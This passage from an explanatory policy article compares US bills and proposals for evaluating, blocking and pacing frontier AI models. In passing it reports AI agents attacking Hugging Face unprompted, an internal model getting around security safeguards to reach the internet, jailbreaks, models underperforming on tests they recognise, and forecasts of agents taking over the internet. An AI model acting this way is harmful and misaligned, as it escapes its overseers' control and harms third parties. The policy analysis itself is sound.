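Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

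The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
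| Against what standard? | No binding federal safety standard | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Safety standards set by the government | No standard for a safe model; a court applies a test of imminent catastrophe |
| What can the government do? | Block a dangerous model | Refuse approval | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Ask a federal court to block it |
| Can states have stronger laws? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, for most laws on frontier AI |

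The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require tests before a developer uses a model internally as well as before release, and would make the developer liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability fits the Hugging Face attack, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that violations would bring civil penalties. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow.

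Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the few tests that government testers already run.

In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups set out what it considered the minimum for a federal law: binding standards written by the government, independent examination before internal and external deployment, and room for stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act meets all of these demands. The FRONTIER Act does not meet the first, and the MONITOR Act requires approval before release but apparently not before internal deployment.

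In September, senators were negotiating a separate bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would have let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. They also wanted to override state laws, which none of the three later bills would do.

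### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. In the developer's own tests, the model breaks into a well-defended network in one attempt out of ten when its safeguards are off. Testers have also found one jailbreak that sometimes gets past the safeguards. The developer wants its staff to start using the model tomorrow and hopes to release it in six weeks.

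Under the June order, the developer offers the model to the government. If the NSA decides that it qualifies, officials test its ability to hack for up to 30 days, while the company's staff are already using it. Officials who are worried can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but to make it wait they must persuade it or rely on some other law, so they have to make the case for delay. When the 30 days end, the developer may share the model with its trusted partners and release it to the public on its own schedule.

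Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation examines the model and reports the one-in-ten result. Since no binding standard sets a limit on hacking ability, the evaluator can describe the danger but cannot fail the model. The release goes ahead unless the government steps in, so it also goes ahead if the regulator is too slow to act.

Under the MONITOR Act, independent evaluators also test the model, but the developer needs approval to release it. The jailbreak counts against the developer, which has to persuade the regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the regulator takes three months instead of six weeks, the release is delayed until it decides. Congress could add a deadline after which approval is automatic, but that would shift the burden back to the government whenever it was short of staff. The developer's own staff could apparently use the model in the meantime,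 because the approval applies only to release.

Under the **SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators work inside the company and may have seen the hacking results during development. They test the model against the government's standards before staff can use it, so tomorrow's start would be delayed if the tests weren't finished. The developer has to meet those standards, and the Commerce Secretary can separately block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. This would be the most protective of the five designs for a model that stays inside a company. It might still fail to prevent an accident like OpenAI's, which happened before any deployment, unless the evaluators had the authority to stop a test.

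Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator, whom the developer may pay, periodically assesses the company and its models. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department must then make its own detailed case to a federal court. The developer can release the model unless the court agrees with the department, so the government bears the burden of proof and is disadvantaged by any delay.

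### Why Anthropic's draft drew so much criticism

The court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The imagined model above might well pass, because a one-in-ten success rate in a test doesn't show that anyone is about to do $1 billion of damage. California uses similar figures to decide which risks a developer must write about, but they are much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a model.

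The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. This omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, since the court would already have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, but it could still make release more likely in a close case.

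The draft is also weak on evaluators, because they could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits, which is roughly what happened in Gujarat when factories chose and paid their auditors. Anthropic's condition that an evaluator's payment must not depend on the result wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next time.

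Anthropic defends the draft as sensible policies that it has advocated since June. After the criticism, it said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the bill. Hashim accepts that the draft improves on the July FRONTIER Act in some areas, such as companies' security and containment failures. He also thinks its drafters were trying to protect a company that a capricious government had targeted.

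That is a plausible explanation. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the government could not have met the draft's test for blocking Fable 5. A legal process with published reasons and a right of appeal would address most of what went wrong in June. The draft goes much further by making the government wait until a catastrophe is close, and courts are slow compared with an industry that replaces its models within months.

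### Objections to giving the government a veto

Some opponents of licensing worry that officials would reward friendly companies and punish others. The Fable 5 directive shows how hard it would be to rule out such favoritism. Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the jailbroken model did, but the directive covered only Anthropic's models. There may be an innocent explanation, such as Fable 5's greater ability once jailbroken, but officials didn't give one in their letter.

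Requiring repeated approval could make favouritism worse. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a company will avoid misleading a regulator whose approval it will need again, but such a company also has reason to please officials in ways unrelated to safety. However, the government already has a great deal of discretion, and a law that required written reasons and allowed an appeal would leave officials less room for favouritism than they had in June.

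Some secrecy would remain, because if the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models on it and attackers might learn from it. But officials can keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, which kinds of result matter and how often they have objected. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes strengthening the June order by replacing "institutional faith" with verifiable evidence.

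A shortage of experts may be harder to fix. Under another federal proposal, developers could release a model if the reviewers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that such a review would be only as strong as the capacity of the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to keep up. Where a regulator must approve a model before release, a staff shortage delays the product instead.

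Because frontier AI has only about five leading laboratories, the institute suggests, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year. At a cost of $400,000 per employee, including equipment, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would pay for 250 people, or 50 for each laboratory. Testing also needs a lot of computing power, but a staff of that size doesn't look impossible. By contrast, Boeing alone needed far more supervision than the FAA could provide. Recruiting people with the right skills would be harder, since the companies they inspected could pay them much more.

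Delaying a release also has disadvantages for the developer and the public. If AI agents' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so a developer would lose some of its lead over a rival during a month's review. The delay could also keep a useful security tool from hospitals and banks, because under the June order even the trusted partners may have to wait for the government to finish. Neither disadvantage seems large enough to rule out a short review of a few models a year. An open-ended review would be much harder to defend, especially if rivals could release similar models while one company waited.

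Foreign developers are the best reason to doubt that a US veto would work for long. Congress can restrict what a Chinese company sells in the United States, but it can't stop the company from publishing a model's weights. If a comparable open-weight model appears six months later, blocking an American model delays the danger by at most six months. That delay is worth little unless people use it to repair software or prepare vaccines, which is why the order gives trusted partners early access.

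The case for review before release is strongest for American models with published weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the directive of 12 June would have come three days too late.

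## Proposals to limit how fast AI is developed

A veto over release leaves a developer free to train a model, use it internally and start work on the next one. Supporters of upstream constraints want limits on those earlier steps. Their best-known early demand was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company a few months later. No leading developer paused, although biologists had kept to their own halt in 1974.

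### From pausing to pacing

By 2026, many people in the industry wanted something less drastic than a pause. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, either in one country or worldwide.

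Anthropic's chief executive made a similar call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

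Some outside evidence now supports the first reason. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The second reason is a personal forecast, and it's hard to know how much weight to give it.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a good point about technical research, but the 2023 letter proposed another use for the time. Laboratories and independent experts would have written shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The lack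 of such standards is still a problem for auditors and regulators. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

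The other leading developers responded warmly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise on evaluators (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, disagreed and advised developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

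None of these replies included a specific limit. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Leicht (2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*) prefers pacing to a pause, because a country that halts AI progress may have to resume from a worse position. But Leicht also complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack policies its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it might not bring.

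### Amodei's proposals for Congress

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more specific. The essay, published on 30 November, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but it sets out five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises them:

- Companies near the frontier would assess the risks each time they start training a model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
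- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A developer could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

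Amodei's proposal is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October because it includes the power to block training. Hashim thought that draft might even make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. His essay does not commit Anthropic to supporting a particular bill, so the company's next draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

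Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that the driver needs to stop but a 14-day wait only amounts to slowing down to 85.

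Häggström imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a dangerous level, so 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. That total may overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. If, for illustration, each new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would set research back by only about 2.3 days of work at the new speed, or two weeks over six generations. A 90-day wait would set it back by about 15 days each time, or three months in all. Either wait would give staff some time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor, which is probably a better reason for the rule than the delay itself.

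Anthropic gave up more with its other measures. It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

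On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become, with the limits changing over time. This would be a stronger constraint than a waiting period if anyone could measure how smart a system is.

### How the limits would work

The proposals limit different things, so they need different measurements and leave different ways out.

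| Proposal | What it measures | Who enforces it | How a developer could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of training runs | Planned computing operations and evidence of safety | A national regulator | Keep a run just below the threshold, or rely on more post-training |
| Cap on research compute | The share of computing power spent on frontier research | California, under a proposed law | Label research as customer service or safety work |
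| Waiting period | Days before a new model can help with AI research | The developer now; a government if the period becomes law | Freeze an early version to start the clock and keep training a copy |
| Limit on growth | Test results, or inputs such as compute | A new US regulator, under the SAFE AI Act draft | Let a model do badly on the tests |
| Two published clocks | Time to build a model and time to check it | Nobody at first | Make the checks shorter or narrower |

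#### Approving training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a path from notification to approval in which the regulator would set a threshold in computing operations, such as 10^26. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training. A company's application for approval would cover the model's expected abilities, its security and the plans for testing it.

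The number of applications looks manageable for a regulator. The paper predicts that regulation would focus on 5 to 10 companies, each capable of only one or two frontier training runs a year, which would mean 5 to 20 applications a year. Developers now train models faster than that, and post-training matters more than it did, so the real number would probably be higher. Judging the applications would be harder, because a regulator would have to decide whether a model is safe to train before anyone knows what it can do.

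To catch unreported training runs, the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be being used for a secret training run. Inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. A company that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips. This may deter companies more than a fine would, because they can't train frontier models without those chips.

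#### Limiting compute

A California bill, SB 27, would cap the percentage of its computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. It would also impose a waiting period after the last change to a model's weights, during which the developer could train the model, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety work, but not use it to automate frontier research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of the groups sponsoring it.

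The cap would be difficult to enforce. Counting chips is fairly easy, but a chip running an AI agent for a customer looks much like a chip running the same agent for the company's researchers. An auditor could use the puzzle described above to check that a chip is busy, but not to find out what it is doing. California would therefore need access to internal records, or people inside the company who could tell when staff had classified research as something else.

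#### Limiting growth in capabilities

The SAFE AI Act draft would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or how fast developers increase the inputs to them. Suppose the regulator used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that agents can complete, and wanted it to double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. The time horizon would then grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold.

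The regulator would also have to choose a baseline for measuring growth. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, companies that were behind could never catch up. If it compared every model with the best in the field, the limit would mostly constrain the leading company. A developer could try to evade either version by reporting weak test results, and a model that recognises a test might perform poorly on it without being told to.

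Perplexity would be harder to manipulate in this way. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to share comparative figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, thinks perplexity could be useful for pacing if regulators combine it with other measures. Regulators would need those other measures because perplexity reflects pre-training and misses most of what a model gains afterwards. Companies would also need to test their models on the same text, which must not have appeared in any model's training data.

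#### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one, but they would not require anyone to slow down. If a company builds a model every four months and needs six months to check each one, in two years it will have built six and checked four. The public could see the gap growing before anything had gone wrong.

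Any company could start publishing this gap immediately without revealing its technical secrets or losing ground to rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a contract, and later a law, to give outsiders the power to make a developer stop. Otherwise, a developer could publish an alarming gap and carry on. It could also close the gap by checking less, so someone else would have to decide what counts as a proper check.

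### Why a company may not slow down alone

Several executives say that the industry should slow down, but each leads a company that is still racing to develop AI. This isn't necessarily hypocritical. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a disaster caused by either of two companies would cost each of them $100 billion.

| What they do | Revenue | Chance of disaster | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
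| Both race | $10 billion each | 6% | $4 billion each |
| Both slow down | $9 billion each | 1% | $8 billion each |
| One races, one slows down | $15 billion for the racer, $4 billion for the other | 4% | $11 billion for the racer, nothing for the other |

If its rival slows down, a company expects $11 billion from racing and $8 billion from slowing down. If its rival races, it expects $4 billion from racing and nothing from slowing down. Racing pays more in both cases, so both companies race and expect $4 billion each, although they would expect $8 billion each if both slowed down.

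A law can make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does, but only if the expected penalty for racing exceeds $4 billion. If the government catches half of all violations, the fine must be above $8 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make no difference. An order to stop the training run would work better than most fines, because it takes away the gain from racing.

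Verification can help even without a law if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each agrees to slow down as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains $3 billion until its rival finds out, then loses $4 billion in every later period because both are racing again. Cheating is attractive only if it can stay hidden for a long time or if a short lead is enough to win permanently. Many people in the industry think recursive self-improvement could make a short lead decisive, which is a reason to want checks that detect cheating within weeks.

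Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In November, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported.

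The company's reasoning is sound if its pause would do little to reduce the overall risk, but it also depends on how large that risk is. If a disaster cost each company in the example $400 billion instead of $100 billion, slowing down would be the better choice even if the rival raced. The decision also shows that a voluntary commitment offers little protection once it becomes hard to keep, because the company can withdraw it.

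Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway, by at least six weeks. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is very weak evidence, but a leading company can apparently withstand a short delay, though none has tested whether it could withstand a delay of a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that a company can influence its rivals without being in front, but thinks its influence is weaker. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on Vitalik Buterin's website, criticises a related plan in which the careful companies go as fast as they can, build up a lead and then use it to work on safety. The essay argues that this is functionally the same as an ordinary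 race between people who all believe they are the good guys. That seems right unless the leader has committed in advance to when it will stop and someone else can enforce that commitment.

### China and other rivals

An American limit would not bind Chinese developers, whose best models appear to be about six months behind American ones. One commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a Chinese company released on 23 October, scored 162 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. An American model first exceeded that score on 23 April. Abu Baker concludes that American companies could slow down for a month without risking their lead.

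Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and it would shrink if Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

American companies could therefore probably delay briefly and stay ahead of China, but Amodei wants an extra year or two. He says these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a delay that long would use up their whole lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei would tighten export controls on chips and seek agreement with China, but he thinks the more ambitious kinds of agreement are unlikely. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

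To put pressure on other countries, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting them import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI rules. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But according to the paper, such institutions would probably take years or decades to build, and China has good reason to make its own chips in the meantime. The best hope for a long slowdown is probably that the American and Chinese governments come to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites.

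### Delayed benefits and concentrated power

Slower progress could delay useful as well as dangerous technology. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is right, a year's delay could lead to a very large number of deaths, though nobody could identify most of the victims, as is also the case when drug approvals are delayed.

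How much a limit would delay medical progress depends on what it covers. A pause on all training would hold back medical models too. SB 27's waiting period would let a developer sell a new model to a hospital or drug company while forbidding its use in frontier AI research. Medicine would still have to wait longer for the next model. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, replies that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could set the technology back by years, as Thierer believes happened to nuclear power, but this supports a limit only if the limit makes such an accident much less likely.

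Another objection is that limits would strengthen the companies and officials who control them. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel, which is why Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would also favor the leader, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down.

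The objection is much stronger against private agreements than against laws. If a legislature sets the limit and an agency enforces it, companies don't need to discuss their plans with one another, and the public can see the rule. Having to approve training runs would still give officials considerable power over a few firms. The paper on four institutions also considers a single public-private project for all frontier training, which would concentrate power even more.

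*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI is developed. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both companies and governments. It could judge more fairly how much risk is acceptable, but it would need governments to enforce its decision.

### Progress without more compute

A limit on compute slows AI development less if developers can make equally capable models with less compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that its proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or companies learned to spread training over many sites. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, an older talk on how quickly AI might advance, suggests that AI systems doing research could improve algorithms considerably faster, even without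 a large increase in the compute available for experiments. The industry now plans to use AI this way.

SB 27 deals with part of this problem, because its cap covers the computing power used for experiments and research agents as well as for large training runs. If finding better methods takes many experiments, the cap will slow that work too. If AI can find them mostly by reasoning, with few experiments, a company could make rapid progress within the cap. Researchers don't know which is closer to the truth, so it would be safer to combine a compute cap with limits based on what models can do than to rely on the cap alone.

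### A lawsuit to stop development

Rather than wait for a law, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

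An order like this would constrain development in advance, through a court instead of a regulator. It would bind all five companies at once, so none would lose ground to the others, but developers outside the case could catch up. The judge would have to define "most advanced", decide what the companies must prove before they could resume, and supervise them without a technical staff. Courts also usually want evidence of a specific unlawful practice, and a general warning about the future is weak evidence of one.

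If the executives' warnings become evidence against their companies, lawyers will advise other executives to keep quiet, even if the suit fails. That would weaken public discussion of AI risk, which has depended heavily on insiders willing to say that their own products might be dangerous.
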